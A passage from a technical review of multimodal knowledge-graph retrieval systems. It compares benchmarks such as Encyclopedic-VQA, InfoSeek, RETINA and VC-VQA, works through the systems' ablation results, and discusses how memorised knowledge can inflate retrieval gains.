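The test is small. GPT-4o's scores in the six conditions correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 237 (one question seems to be missing from the model runs). For a score near 50%, the standard error is

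√(0.5 × 0.5 / 237) = 0.032,

or about three percentage points. The 36% that unaided search closes is a ratio of two differences, so it is less certain than the scores themselves, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to a half. The difference between searching with GPT-4o's vision and searching with human descriptions is much safer. It comes to 54 questions, far more than chance would produce.

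For the check, GPT-4o had to say whether the knowledge found so far was "sufficient". When the team changed this word in the prompt to "necessary", accuracy fell by 5.5 points, more than a quarter of what GPT-4o had gained from the search, and recall fell by 8.7 points. The team had developed the prompts on InternVL2.5-78B, so other wordings might have suited GPT-4o better, and 51% may not be the best it could do with this graph.

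GPT-4o also graded the answers, including its own. Two experienced players checked 200 of its verdicts for each of three models. Both players agreed with 92.5% of the verdicts on GPT-4o's answers, 90.0% of those on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 95.5% of those on Ovis2-16B's. These figures show no obvious favouritism, but they don't show whether the mistakes helped or hurt the model being graded. A lenient grader would affect comparisons between models more than the comparison between GPT-4o's six conditions, because the same grader marked all six.

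The study reports little about reliability beyond accuracy, with no figures for refusals or confidence. None of the prompts offers a way to decline, and the last one asks for the answer without any analysis. If GPT-4o answered every question, it was wrong on 49% with its own vision, on 26% with human descriptions and on 14% when it had the right facts. Ideally, a model would report when a search returns nothing useful, but the test gives it no reason to.

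### A graph that always has the answer

Every question in the test comes with a part of the graph that answers it. This is a sensible way to find where a search fails, because a missing fact can never be the reason, but it also makes the graph look more useful than a typical one would be. Most questions also need only a few steps through the graph. Wang and colleagues infer this because searching all the nearby entities first worked better than following one path to its end, and they count it as a limitation.

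Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2026), a different team, tested retrieval without the guarantee in *MKG-RAG-Bench*. They used an existing multimodal graph of medical knowledge for two established sets of questions about medical images, VQA-RAD and SLAKE, which the graph wasn't built to answer. Every retrieval method they tried gave worse answers than no retrieval, as measured by BLEU, a score for word overlap with the reference answer. They think the graph probably lacked facts that the questions needed, and that the search filled the model's input with irrelevant ones. They didn't test the two explanations separately, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

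They responded by writing new questions from the graph. They hid one part of a stored triple and had GPT-5 turn the rest into a question, so the graph was certain to contain the answer. The Monster Hunter test has the same guarantee, so both benchmarks measure how well a system finds a fact that the graph holds, but not how often a graph will hold the fact that somebody wants.

Guaranteeing coverage also takes a lot of work: three experts were needed to cover 22 monsters, and they mostly covered how the monsters fight. Building a graph automatically takes less work, but the graph can only contain what its sources do, and *M³KG-RAG* (2025) lists poor coverage of long-tail entities among the limitations of its own graph. People may therefore have to build graphs by hand for the subjects where models need them most.

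### Whether newer models see better

The models in the Monster Hunter test date from 2024 and early 2025, and today's models would very likely score higher. How much higher depends largely on whether models have become better at recognising specialised movements. *VideoNet* (Yadav, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill in models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using clips of 1,000 actions from 37 fields, including figure skating, suturing and crochet.

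In the main test, a model sees a clip and chooses between four actions from the same field, three of them wrong but deliberately similar to the right one. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 69.9% right and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B got 45.0%, where guessing would give 25%. These scores aren't comparable to the Monster Hunter ones, because choosing from four options is easier than naming an attack and training data presumably covers real sports and crafts better than it covers a game. They do suggest that good models still had difficulty recognising specialised movements in 2026.

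A second experiment is closer to a graph search. Yadav and colleagues asked people and models whether a clip showed a particular action, first without examples and then with up to three example clips of the action. A model using the Monster Hunter graph likewise has to compare the graph's clips with the clip in the question. Three examples raised the accuracy of people with no expertise by 13.6 points, from 69.1% to about 83%. The models gained only 2.9 points on average. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 7.0, but Gemini lost 4.8.

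This matches the difference between GPT-4o and the volunteer who had never played Monster Hunter. People can recognise an unfamiliar movement after seeing a few examples, and the models Yadav and colleagues tested were much worse at this. If newer models still struggle with it, adding more clips to a graph won't help them much, even if the clips are well chosen. Written descriptions of what distinguishes each attack might help more, since all the models tested on Monster Hunter searched better when they had text to compare.

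Training is another option where there are enough examples. Yadav and colleagues trained Molmo2-4B, a small open model, on a large collection of automatically labelled clips. Its accuracy on VideoNet rose by 11.5 points, putting it ahead of the 8-billion-parameter open models they tested. They started from 8 million web videos and used titles and transcripts to work out which action each clip showed. Few obscure subjects have anything like that much video, so training is not an option for most of them.

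## Graphs built from Wikipedia for questions about pictures

Researchers have had models build graphs from existing articles, because nobody is likely to build one by hand for all the world's species, lakes and museums, as players did for Monster Hunter. *mKG-RAG* (Yuan, Ning and colleagues, 2026) does this with Wikipedia articles and their pictures. With these graphs and some further training, a small open model's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 36.3% on one large set of questions about photographs, and from 8.6% to 40.5% on another. Following the links between entities seems to account for only a small part of the gain.

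### Encyclopedic-VQA and InfoSeek

Both sets pair a photograph with a question that Wikipedia can answer. Encyclopedic-VQA has 221,000 question-answer pairs. Its photographs come from iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife, and from a Google collection of landmarks, according to *mRAG* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Typical questions are about the surface area of a lake, the length of a velodrome's track, or what forms a ring on the larger end of a bird's egg. Most of the 5,800 test questions are single-hop, meaning one article contains the answer. About 1,000 are two-hop and need a second article that the first one leads to.

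InfoSeek is larger, with 1.3 million questions. Yuan and colleagues used the 73,000 in its validation set, which covers entities and questions that don't appear in the training set. Encyclopedic-VQA uses a small language model to judge whether an answer means the same as the reference, while InfoSeek's scoring compares the wording and allows some leeway for numbers, so scores on the two benchmarks can't be compared.

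### From an article to a graph

Before any question arrives, mKG-RAG turns each article into a small graph of its own:

1. A multimodal model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, reads the article piece by piece. It lists the entities with a short description of each, and the relations between them.
2. A separate network finds the objects in each picture, draws a box around each one and predicts how they relate to each other.
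3. Llama looks at the picture and the two lists, and pairs each object or relation with the entity or relation in the text that it depicts. The system stores that part of the picture with the text.
4. The system merges entities that appear more than once in the article.

Suppose an article about a lake mentions a castle on its shore and includes a photograph of both. The network can label the castle only as a building, but Llama can pair the box with the castle's name because the name appears in the article. Yuan and colleagues don't report how often the extraction or the pairing goes wrong.

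A retriever compares the combined photograph and question with the articles and fetches the ten closest. The system merges their graphs and picks the ten entities and relations that best match the query. It then adds their direct neighbours, except those too unlike the query. The answering model gets the photograph, the question, the selected parts of the graph and the passages they came from. Because the model still reads text from the articles, the graph serves partly as an index to that text.

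### How much accuracy rose

Yuan and colleagues compared their system with several that retrieve text without a graph, including EchoSight, ReflectiVA and mR²AG. For EchoSight and ReflectiVA, the table gives the better result from two search settings on each benchmark.

| System | Further training of the answering model | Encyclopedic-VQA | InfoSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE, nothing retrieved | No | 16.0% | 8.6% |
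| EchoSight | No | 24.9% | 30.4% |
| mKG-RAG | No | 26.1% | 32.1% |
| ReflectiVA | Yes | 35.5% | 40.1% |
| mR²AG | Yes | – | 40.2% |
| mKG-RAG | Yes | 36.3% | 40.5% |

Without further training, retrieval with mKG-RAG raised scores by 10.1 points on Encyclopedic-VQA and 23.5 on InfoSeek. It also improved ten other models on Encyclopedic-VQA by 8.7 points on average. Qwen2.5-VL gained about as much at 32 billion parameters as at 3 billion.

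Fine-tuning the answering model on the two benchmarks' training questions added another 10.2 and 8.4 points. Some of this gain may come from learning to match the phrasing used in grading, especially on InfoSeek.

mKG-RAG leads the best systems without a graph by less than one point on both benchmarks, and with 5,800 questions, its 0.8-point lead on Encyclopedic-VQA could be chance. It is better than the table suggests in one respect, because it used the same settings on both benchmarks, while ReflectiVA needed a different setting for each. The ReflectiVA setting that scored 35.5% on Encyclopedic-VQA scored only 28.3% on InfoSeek.

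Even the best version failed on about 60% of the questions. Yuan and colleagues don't separate wrong answers from refusals, so in their examples GPT-4o's "I can't answer without specific details" counts as a failure.

### Relations or better-chosen text

To find out which parts of the system matter, the team removed them one at a time from the fine-tuned version.

| Version | Encyclopedic-VQA | InfoSeek |
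|---|---|---|
| Full system | 36.3% | 40.5% |
| No expansion to neighbours | 35.0% | 40.1% |
| Articles found from the photograph alone | 31.6% | 38.4% |
| Passages in place of graph retrieval | 28.2% | 33.0% |

Replacing graph retrieval with passages lowered scores by 8.1 and 7.5 points. Removing the expansion, the only step that follows links through the graph, lowered them by 1.3 and 0.4, so following links contributes little. Relations could still help in other ways, since the system also searches their descriptions and shows them to the answering model, and no test removes only those uses.

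The drop in score from switching to passages also overstates the benefit of the graph form, because the switch changed the search as well. The full system searches the graph with the photograph and the question, using a retriever trained on 221,000 examples from Encyclopedic-VQA. The passage version searches with the question and a written caption of the photograph. Yuan and colleagues also tested a version that searches the graph with the question and a caption, which is a fairer comparison. It scored 34.9% on Encyclopedic-VQA, 6.7 points above passages, but only 29.1% on InfoSeek, 3.9 points below passages. This comparison is also imperfect, because the two versions may have used different text encoders, but it suggests that on InfoSeek the trained retriever produced the gain and the graph helped only in combination with it.

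The fine-tuned system gained 22.6 points over LLaVA-MORE on single-hop questions but only 9.6 on two-hop questions (from 17.1% to 26.7%), where links should be most useful. The two-hop gain is smaller partly because the graph contains only the ten articles that the first search returned. A second article that doesn't resemble the photograph or the question will probably be missing, so no link can lead to it.

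The gain more likely comes from the graph breaking long articles into small pieces that a search can match precisely. Even with only the best-matching entity or relation and its neighbours, the fine-tuned system scored 29.2% on Encyclopedic-VQA, slightly more than with passages. The amount of text probably doesn't explain the gain, since generating an answer took about as long with the graph as in a simpler passage system.

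Systems without a graph can also choose their text well. ReflectiVA trains the answering model to judge which passages are relevant, and it came within a point of mKG-RAG. Without a graph or any training, Hu and colleagues raised accuracy by 2.3 points on Encyclopedic-VQA and 0.7 on InfoSeek by having a model re-rank the retrieved articles and passing on only the best one. These results suggest that the gains of graph-based systems come from compact, well-chosen evidence rather than from relations, at least for questions that one article can answer.

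### When the right article is missing

A graph built from ten retrieved articles can't supply a fact that appears only in another article. The right article was among the ten for only 46.2% of questions on Encyclopedic-VQA, compared with 78.0% on InfoSeek, partly because the system had to search two million articles for Encyclopedic-VQA and 100,000 for InfoSeek. Finding the right article is close to naming the thing in the photograph, so this is much the same failure as on WorldVQA and ViQuAE.

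We can roughly estimate what these misses cost. Suppose that, when the right article is missing, the model does as well as LLaVA-MORE does with nothing retrieved. On Encyclopedic-VQA, it would then answer 16% of the other 53.8% of questions, which is 8.6% of the total. The remaining 27.7 points come from the 46.2% of questions with the right article, so accuracy on those is

27.7 / 46.2 = 60%.

By the same calculation, a retriever that always found the right article would raise accuracy on InfoSeek from 41% to about 50%, a smaller gain than the rise from 36% to about 60% on Encyclopedic-VQA.

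We can check the estimate against one of the tests above. When the team searched for articles using only the photograph, the share of Encyclopedic-VQA questions with the right article in the top ten fell by 10.0 points. The estimate predicts that accuracy would fall by 10.0 × (0.60 − 0.16), or 4.4 points, and it fell by 4.7. For InfoSeek, the estimate predicts a drop of 2.9 points, and the actual drop was 2.1.

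So failure to find the entity is the main limit on Encyclopedic-VQA. On InfoSeek, more of the errors happen after the system has found the article, so a better reader or a better choice of text within the article would help. Models can answer most of the questions in both datasets when given exactly the right text. *Breaking the Visual Shortcuts in Multimodal Knowledge-Based Retrieval* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports that a different model, VILA-13B, scored 88.2% on Encyclopedic-VQA and 76.5% on InfoSeek under that condition.

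### A cheaper graph and a smaller encyclopedia

Having a large model read every article takes a lot of computation. *MG2-RAG* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses conventional language software that picks out names and applies grammatical rules. For example, the rules turn "Apple was founded by Steve Jobs" into the triple Steve Jobs → found → Apple. An image model then looks for each named entity in the article's pictures and marks where it appears. Building graphs this way was on average 43 times faster than with the fastest earlier graph system timed in the paper. A graph of 100,000 articles took 63 hours on one graphics card.

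MG²-RAG's score of 47.8% on Encyclopedic-VQA can't be compared directly with mKG-RAG's 26.1% without fine-tuning, although both used the same 8-billion-parameter language model. Dai and colleagues searched a sample of 100,000 articles instead of two million. This makes the search much easier, because the sample has far fewer wrong articles but must still include most of the articles that the questions need, since the right one was in the top fifty for 83.9% of questions. EchoSight, which has no graph, scored 47.2% under these conditions and at most 24.9% in Yuan and colleagues' comparison. Dai and colleagues rightly leave mKG-RAG's Encyclopedic-VQA score out of their table.

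Their results depend on the size of the collection. When they cut it from 100,000 articles to 5,000, keeping the ones needed for the answers, Qwen3.5-27B's score rose from 52.2% to 60.2% on Encyclopedic-VQA and from 37.9% to 42.3% on InfoSeek.

On InfoSeek, both teams searched 100,000 articles, and before fine-tuning MG²-RAG scored 32.6% and mKG-RAG scored 32.1%. Even this comparison is approximate, because the test conditions must have differed. A standard image search with the CLIP encoder found the right article in its top ten for 70.9% of questions in one paper and 59.6% in the other. The two systems are probably about equally accurate, which would still make the cheaper one preferable.

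MG²-RAG also gives useful evidence about relations. It first scores every passage, picture and entity by its similarity to the query, and then spreads those scores along the graph's links with a version of PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages:

new scores = α × (scores passed along the links) + (1 − α) × (original scores)

The system repeats this until the scores settle, then gives the highest-scoring passages to the answering model. By then, a share α² of the total score has travelled along two or more links. On Encyclopedic-VQA, α is 0.2, so that share is 4%. A relation between two entities can affect a passage only through at least two links, one between the entities and one from the second entity to its passage. A picture's score can reach the passage it illustrates through a single link.

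When spreading was switched off, the share of questions with the right article ranked first fell from 57.8% to 25.5%. Dai and colleagues conclude that spreading is crucial for finding structurally related evidence. However, with α at 0.05, only 0.25% of the score travels more than one link, and the system still ranked the right article first for 55.1% of questions. Nearly all the benefit must therefore come from the first link, which connects passages with their own pictures and entities. Relations between entities could account for two or three percentage points at most.

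Newer models also gain from this kind of retrieval. On a sample of 1,000 questions from each benchmark, GPT-5.2's score rose from 40.3% to 60.3% on Encyclopedic-VQA and from 29.3% to 39.3% on InfoSeek. But two other graph systems, VaLiK and MMGraphRAG, lowered scores even when all the necessary evidence was available. Dai and colleagues ran them on the 5,000-article collection that contains this evidence. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 15% to 17% with them on Encyclopedic-VQA and under 3% on InfoSeek, compared with about 23% on each without retrieval. The InfoSeek scores are so close to zero that the systems may have been poorly set up for the task.

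### Photographs that point straight to the article

Encyclopedic-VQA and InfoSeek may also be poor tests of relations because their photographs nearly always show the subject of the article that contains the answer. Lee and colleagues call this a visual shortcut, since a retriever can find the article by matching pictures and ignore the question. When they trained a retriever called MuKA on photographs alone, its recall on Encyclopedic-VQA was nearly 90% of its recall with both photographs and questions.

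Hu and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Using only the photograph to search 50,000 articles, the EVA-CLIP encoder ranked the right article in its top five for about 81% of questions on both benchmarks. Adding the question lowered this to about 77%. Another retriever, GME, improved a lot when given the question, but did no better than EVA-CLIP did with the photograph alone.

The shortcut is fine for some purposes. Someone who photographs a moth and asks what it eats wants the article about that moth. But a system rarely needs relations to answer such questions, so they can't show how valuable relations would be for questions that depend on them.

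To test that case, Lee and colleagues made RETINA, a benchmark in which the photograph shows something related to the subject of the article containing the answer, rather than the subject itself. One example shows a reservoir in northern England and asks which cycling route crosses its dam. The answer is in the article on the Pennine Cycleway. They generated the questions automatically. For the test, people selected 2,000 that had a single answer and needed both the photograph and the text.

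They also built a retriever, MIMIR, which stores each article with pictures of the other things it mentions. This table shows how often each method ranked the right article in its top five. "New articles" are those that had no questions in the training data.

| Method | Encyclopedic-VQA | InfoSeek | RETINA, familiar articles | RETINA, new articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuKA | 64.9% | 51.7% | 20.8% | 8.6% |
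| mKG-RAG | 35.8% | 45.7% | 25.8% | 22.8% |
| mKG-RAG, starting from MuKA's articles | 37.2% | 48.4% | 28.2% | 24.9% |
| MIMIR | 65.8% | 53.3% | 43.2% | 36.9% |

MuKA's performance drops sharply on RETINA, as we would expect if it relies on the shortcut. MIMIR does much better because it can match a photograph of the reservoir to the cycleway article. Adding more pictures of the article's own subject didn't help, so the improvement doesn't come simply from storing more pictures.

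Lee and colleagues emphasise that MIMIR beats mKG-RAG everywhere, but the comparison between MuKA and mKG-RAG starting from MuKA's articles is more interesting. The graph stage made the ranking far worse on Encyclopedic-VQA but almost tripled recall on new articles in RETINA. It seems to help when the answer depends on how two things are related, and to hurt when matching the photograph is enough. The loss on Encyclopedic-VQA may be exaggerated, because mKG-RAG selects facts, which Lee and colleagues had to convert into a ranking of articles. The gain on RETINA is harder to dismiss, since the same conversion should have lowered recall there too.

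MIMIR gets its results by storing which things are related and what they look like, without naming the relations. RETINA shows that a system needs to use these connections when it first searches for articles, whereas mKG-RAG builds its graph only after that search. RETINA doesn't show that structure is useless, because what MIMIR stores is close to what a multimodal graph contains.

### Facts that exist only in pictures

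A text-based graph also leaves out whatever nobody has written down, such as what a person wore at a particular event or how a building looked a century ago. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entity Recognition*, built a benchmark called VC-VQA to test this along with other uses of pictures. It has 30,000 questions of three kinds, in equal numbers:

- The answer is visible only in another picture of the same thing.
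- The question describes someone or something in the photograph by appearance and asks for a fact about them. It might ask when the man in the red scarf was born.
- The question gives a fact and asks about appearance. It might ask what the person born in 1962 is wearing.

They tested 21 models first without help, then with the names of the relevant entities, and then with the exact text or picture that contains the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall without help.

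| Kind of question | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | With names | With the exact evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in another picture | 57.0% | 57.5% | 86.4% |
| From appearance to fact | 60.2% | 88.4% | 89.9% |
| From fact to appearance | 54.1% | 93.2% | 93.4% |

For the two kinds of question about the given photograph, supplying names raised scores by about 39 points on average across all the models, almost as much as supplying the evidence itself. This agrees with the ViQuAE results and probably has the same limitation, since many subjects are well known and some photographs come from a collection of celebrity pictures. Part of the gain may also come from commercial models refusing to identify people, as on WorldVQA. GPT-4o scored 10.4% on the appearance-to-fact questions without names, far below the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B (39.9%), but 70.4% with them.

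When the answer was in another picture, supplying names raised scores by only about one point on average. Ma and colleagues conclude that acquiring detailed visual knowledge is the main bottleneck. The results support this for facts that only a picture records, but for the other two kinds of question the obstacle is still largely naming. With nothing to look up, nearly all scores on the questions answered by another picture were between 47% and 58%, whatever the model's size. This may be because about half of those questions ask about features that look the same in both pictures, so the model can answer from the photograph it already has.

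Retrieval recovered only a little of what the models were missing. Ma and colleagues built a collection of Wikipedia text and pictures that included wrong entries deliberately similar to the right ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57.1% overall on its own and 57.4% with a single search of the collection. An agent that could crop the photograph and search several times reached 61.9%. The model scored 89.9% when given the exact evidence, so the agent achieved about 15% of the possible improvement over the model alone.

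Neither method used a knowledge graph. But MG²-RAG would have trouble with the first kind of question for a different reason, because it uses pictures to find passages but gives the answering model only the passages. A system can supply a visual fact only by giving the model the picture or a description that happens to mention the right detail.

### Sound and video

In *M3KG-RAG*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2026) extended automatic graph building to audio and video. They had a language model add detail to the captions of existing clips, extract triples and attach descriptions of the entities. Each triple stays linked to the clip it came from.

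For a new clip, the system looks for similar stored clips, comparing sound with sound and video with video, and collects their triples. It then uses detection models to remove triples that mention things that can't be seen or heard in the new clip, and a small language model to remove those that don't help with the question.

The main test, VALOR, asks for a description of what can be seen and heard in a video, and a language model scores the answers. Qwen2.5-Omni's score rose from 32.4 to 44.7. The team also tested the search and the pruning separately:

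| Compares sound with sound and video with video | Prunes the triples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 36.6 |
| No | Yes | 37.0 |
| Yes | No | 40.9 |
| Yes | Yes | 44.7 |

Pruning added 3.8 points when the search compared items of the same type, but almost nothing when it compared clips with text. Careful selection helps only if the search has found useful evidence, much as mKG-RAG's selection depends on the first ten articles.

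VALOR is a poor test of rare knowledge, because describing a scene seldom requires it. The graph also came from the benchmarks' own training clips, so some of the gain may come from giving the model descriptions of similar scenes. On a set of questions about video alone, Qwen2.5-Omni gained only 2.1 points.

Park and colleagues attribute much of their system's advantage over VAT-KG, an earlier audio-visual graph, to longer chains of relations. With Qwen2.5-Omni, their system beat VAT-KG on VALOR by 9.2 points. With GPT-4o, a stronger model, it scored 56.5 and VAT-KG scored 55.9, while GPT-4o alone scored 46.0. VAT-KG, which consists mostly of single-step facts, therefore gave GPT-4o nearly the same gain.

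## The same graph used to find evidence and to present it

A knowledge graph can help a search find text it would otherwise miss, and it can present facts to the model in a compact form. mKG-RAG uses its graph both ways, but its component tests changed several things at once, so they can't show which use matters more. *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues, 2026) tested the two uses separately with the same graph.

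Searching with the graph made all four models more accurate on questions where ordinary search had missed evidence. Adding facts from the graph to the prompt did not consistently help and usually made answers less faithful. Most of the questions are about text, so the results apply to photographs only once the system has a name to search with.

### One graph, two uses

The team used three collections: 100 computer science papers from the SPIQA dataset, 2,964 Wikipedia paragraphs from HotpotQA (a set of questions that each need two articles to answer), and 1,000 pages of scientific articles from PubLayNet. GPT-4o mini extracted triples from the text of each collection, and the system recorded which paper, article or page each triple came from.

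Without the graph, the model gets the three passages most similar to the question *q*, each up to 500 characters long:

text(*q*) = top 3 passages by similarity to *q*

The first use of the graph keeps these passages and adds up to eight triples to the prompt:

facts(*q*) = { triples that match an entity named in *q* and come from a source already in text(*q*) }

The second use adds no triples. It looks up which sources the graph connects to the entities named in the question, and adds up to two passages from those that the first search missed:

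found(*q*) = text(*q*) ∪ top 2 { passages from sources linked to an entity in *q* but not in text(*q*) }

One HotpotQA question asks for the 2001 population of the place where Kirton End is located. The answer, 35,124, is in the article on Boston, Lincolnshire, which the question doesn't mention. Similarity search ranks the Boston passage low because it shares almost no words with the question.

If the search has found only the Kirton End article, the first use of the graph can add a triple that places Kirton End in Boston. It can't add the population, because that fact comes from an article the search didn't retrieve. In the second use, the system follows the link from Kirton End to the Boston article, ranks that article's passages against the question, and can add the one with the census figure.

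The first use could add facts that the model hadn't seen, so Jonah and colleagues aren't quite right to describe it as only restating evidence that the model already has. The rule compares sources, not passages. A SPIQA paper has about 85 passages on average, and once the search has retrieved one of them, a triple can come from any of them.

### What each use did

Besides accuracy, the team measured evidence completeness, the share of questions for which the system retrieved at least one passage from every source needed. The measure is lenient because the wrong paragraph of the right paper counts. On SPIQA questions that need only one paper, completeness was 100%, but the models answered 67% to 77% correctly without the graph.

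The table covers three sets of 50 questions. Cross-paper questions require two SPIQA papers. Bridge questions, like the one about Kirton End, require a second article that the first one leads to. Comparison questions name both of their subjects.

| Questions | Use of the graph | Complete evidence | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Llama 4 Scout | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
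| Cross-paper | None | 50% | 62% | 82% | 78% | 70% |
| Cross-paper | Facts in prompt | 50% | 70% | 78% | 82% | 76% |
| Cross-paper | Search | 72% | 90% | 88% | 82% | 84% |
| Bridge | None | 22% | 52% | 34% | 52% | 56% |
| Bridge | Facts in prompt | 22% | 48% | 40% | 54% | 60% |
| Bridge | Search | 46% | 72% | 56% | 66% | 68% |
| Comparison | None | 86% | 88% | 92% | 96% | 92% |
| Comparison | Facts in prompt | 86% | 90% | 90% | 92% | 92% |
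| Comparison | Search | 98% | 88% | 94% | 98% | 92% |

On the bridge questions, graph-guided search raised accuracy by 12 to 22 percentage points, or 17 on average. More complete evidence explains most of this. Without the graph, the models answered 97.7% of bridge questions correctly when the evidence was complete and 34.6% when it wasn't. The graph completed the evidence for another 24% of the questions, so we would expect a gain of about

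0.24 × (0.977 − 0.346) = 0.15,

or 15 points.

Including facts in the prompt raised average accuracy by 3.5 points on cross-paper questions and 2 points on bridge questions, but lowered it by 1 point on comparison questions. These averages combine gains for some models with losses for others. The facts may provide a small benefit, but the study is too small to detect it.

The effect on faithfulness, which another language model judged, was clearer. When facts were added, faithfulness fell in 17 of 24 comparisons across the six sets of text questions and four models, rose in four and did not change in three. Graph-guided search raised faithfulness for every model on both the cross-paper and bridge questions. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) suggest in *When Is Graph Structure Worth Its Cost?* that one reason triples might mislead a model is that a short relation can leave out dates, conditions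 or the word "not".

The experiment doesn't show that facts in a prompt are useless in general, because the two uses of the graph differ in two ways. One adds triples and the other adds passages, and only the passages can come from a new source. Adding triples from newly found articles would separate the effect of form from the effect of source, and could have supplied the population of Boston.

### Does the extra text help by itself?

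Graph-guided search gives the model up to five passages, while ordinary search gives three, so it might help only because it supplies more text. Jonah and colleagues used the comparison questions to check this. One of these is whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Since both names are in the question, similarity search can usually find both articles without a graph.

The graph added passages to almost every question in both HotpotQA sets. It raised average accuracy by 17 points on bridge questions but only 1 on comparison questions, which suggests that the benefit comes from supplying missing evidence rather than from longer input.

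The comparison questions are an imperfect control, however, because the models already answered 92% of them correctly and had little room to improve. A stronger control would give the models the fourth and fifth passages from ordinary search. The missing article might often be among them, especially when several of the first three passages come from the same article. The study doesn't include this test, so it doesn't show how much better the graph is than retrieving more passages.

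It does show that very little of the graph was needed. Following two links instead of one completed the evidence for only one more bridge question. The remaining failures came mostly from the limit of two added passages and from different spellings of the same name. MG²-RAG likewise got nearly all of its benefit from the first link.

### How much weight the gains can bear

Each set has 50 questions, so each question is worth two points. Llama 4 Scout's four-point gain on cross-paper questions amounts to two questions, and it gained the same amount from facts in the prompt. All four models answered the same questions with the same retrieved passages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent tests would be. The gains on bridge questions are more reliable because they amount to six to eleven questions per model.

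The cross-paper questions also favour the graph. The team wrote them about entities that the graph linked to at least two papers, and named the entity in each question, so the graph was certain to contain the necessary link. Some of the questions are rather artificial, such as one that asks how one paper used pretrained word embeddings and what effect they had in another. The bridge questions are better evidence because they come from HotpotQA, which was created without this graph.

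The models are small or inexpensive. Stronger ones may know more of the missing facts or search again when something is missing, but they would still need a source for any fact they had never learned. The collections are also small, which makes the search easier, as it did in the tests of MG²-RAG.

### Answers that only a picture holds

Jonah and colleagues also wrote 35 questions about figures and tables in PubLayNet whose answers appear in neither the caption nor the searchable text. Without pictures, every model scored zero, with or without facts from the graph, because the graph came from the text and so didn't contain the answers.

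When the system also retrieved a picture, accuracy rose to between 5.7% and 11.4%, or two to four of the 35 questions. Pictures were therefore necessary, but the system usually retrieved the wrong one. It ranked the right picture first for only eight questions, and it gave the model only the top-ranked picture. Even if every correct answer came from those eight questions, the models read the answer from the right picture at most half the time. GPT-4o, a more expensive alternative the team tested, got five questions right.

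The search compared each question with a single vector for the whole picture. Twenty-three of the questions asked for a number in a table, and this method is a poor way to find one.

The team also had a model write a second set of 35 questions from the captions alone. For one table about alcohol advertising, the caption-based question asks which categories the table compares, while the picture-based one asks for the value in a particular cell. Models without pictures got 14% to 20% of the caption-based questions right, and models with pictures got 26% to 37%. Anyone using only these questions would overestimate how well the models read figures.

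On SPIQA, 26 figure questions passed both checks for answers in the text. The models answered two or three of them correctly without pictures and zero to two with pictures, so retrieving pictures did not help on these questions.

### Right answers without the evidence

The models often answered correctly when the search had missed part of the evidence, although they were told to use only the supplied evidence or decline. The table shows the results without the graph, averaged over the four models.

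| Questions | Number with incomplete evidence | Right with complete evidence | Right with incomplete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubLayNet, two-part | 3 of 30 | 57% | 0% |
| SPIQA, cross-paper | about 25 of 50 | 85% | 58% |
| HotpotQA, bridge | 39 of 50 | 98% | 35% |
| HotpotQA, comparison | 7 of 50 | 95% | 71% |

Jonah and colleagues suggest that the models had learned many of the answers from Wikipedia and well-known papers, but not from the more obscure PubLayNet pages. If so, a test on familiar material can overstate how much retrieval helps, because the model had already learned some of the answers.

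This warning is sensible, but the contrast between the collections is weak evidence for it. The zero for PubLayNet comes from only three questions. If the models knew the answers to 35% of such questions, and all four knew the same ones, they would still miss all three 27% of the time (0.65³). The questions also differ in how easy they are to guess. A guess on a yes-or-no question about nationality has a good chance of being right, while one PubLayNet question asks for two odds ratios.

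Incomplete evidence can also be enough for an answer. One bridge question is which non-profit media outlet Andrew Jaspan co-founded, and the articles on both Jaspan and the outlet count as necessary evidence. The article on Jaspan may well name the outlet. If the search finds only that article, a correct answer counts as unsupported even though the model could have read the answer there.

A more direct check is to ask the model the questions without retrieving anything. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) recommends comparing the model's score on this check with its score when given the gold evidence. If the first score is high, the benchmark is a poor test of retrieval. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4o answered 74 of 100 questions correctly before any retrieval, and Llama 3.1 answered 49. GPT-4o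 could therefore score 74% on those questions with a useless search system by ignoring what it returned.

Searching the training data for copies of the test questions won't solve this. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) points out that the usual checks don't detect when a model has learned the necessary facts from other text during ordinary training.

Benchmarks on familiar subjects can make a retrieval system look more accurate than it would be on an obscure game or species, because the model can fill in what the search misses. They can also understate how much good retrieval adds on rare subjects, because the model needs less help with familiar ones.

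Even comparing a model's scores with and without retrieval can overstate the benefit of retrieving relevant evidence. On the general-knowledge part of MKG-RAG-Bench, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5 matched the reference answer exactly on 5.0% of questions with nothing retrieved, 9.0% with five random triples and 16.8% with the best retriever. The random triples more likely helped by showing GPT-5 how short and simply worded the answers should be than by supplying relevant facts, since five triples drawn from 25,517 would almost never include the right one. About a third of the apparent gain from retrieval therefore needed no relevant evidence. Wang and colleagues instead take the gain from random triples as a sign that GPT-5 can use relevant facts when they happen to appear.

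In the same test, when a picture replaced the name in the question, a graph search that used only the words scored 8.4%, about the same as random triples (8.1%). A search that also compared pictures scored 17.6%.

### Other comparisons of graph and plain retrieval

Independent results support the idea that graphs are better at finding text than at replacing it. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) compared several systems on the same documents with the same answering model, Llama-3.1-8B. One of the systems, HippoRAG2, uses a graph of entities to choose passages and gives the model the original text. The scores measure word overlap with the reference answers. Most questions in the Natural Questions dataset can be answered from one passage.

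| What the model receives | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Triples only | 25.0 | 34.3 |
| Triples and their source text | 42.6 | 50.3 |
| Passages from plain search | 60.0 | 64.8 |
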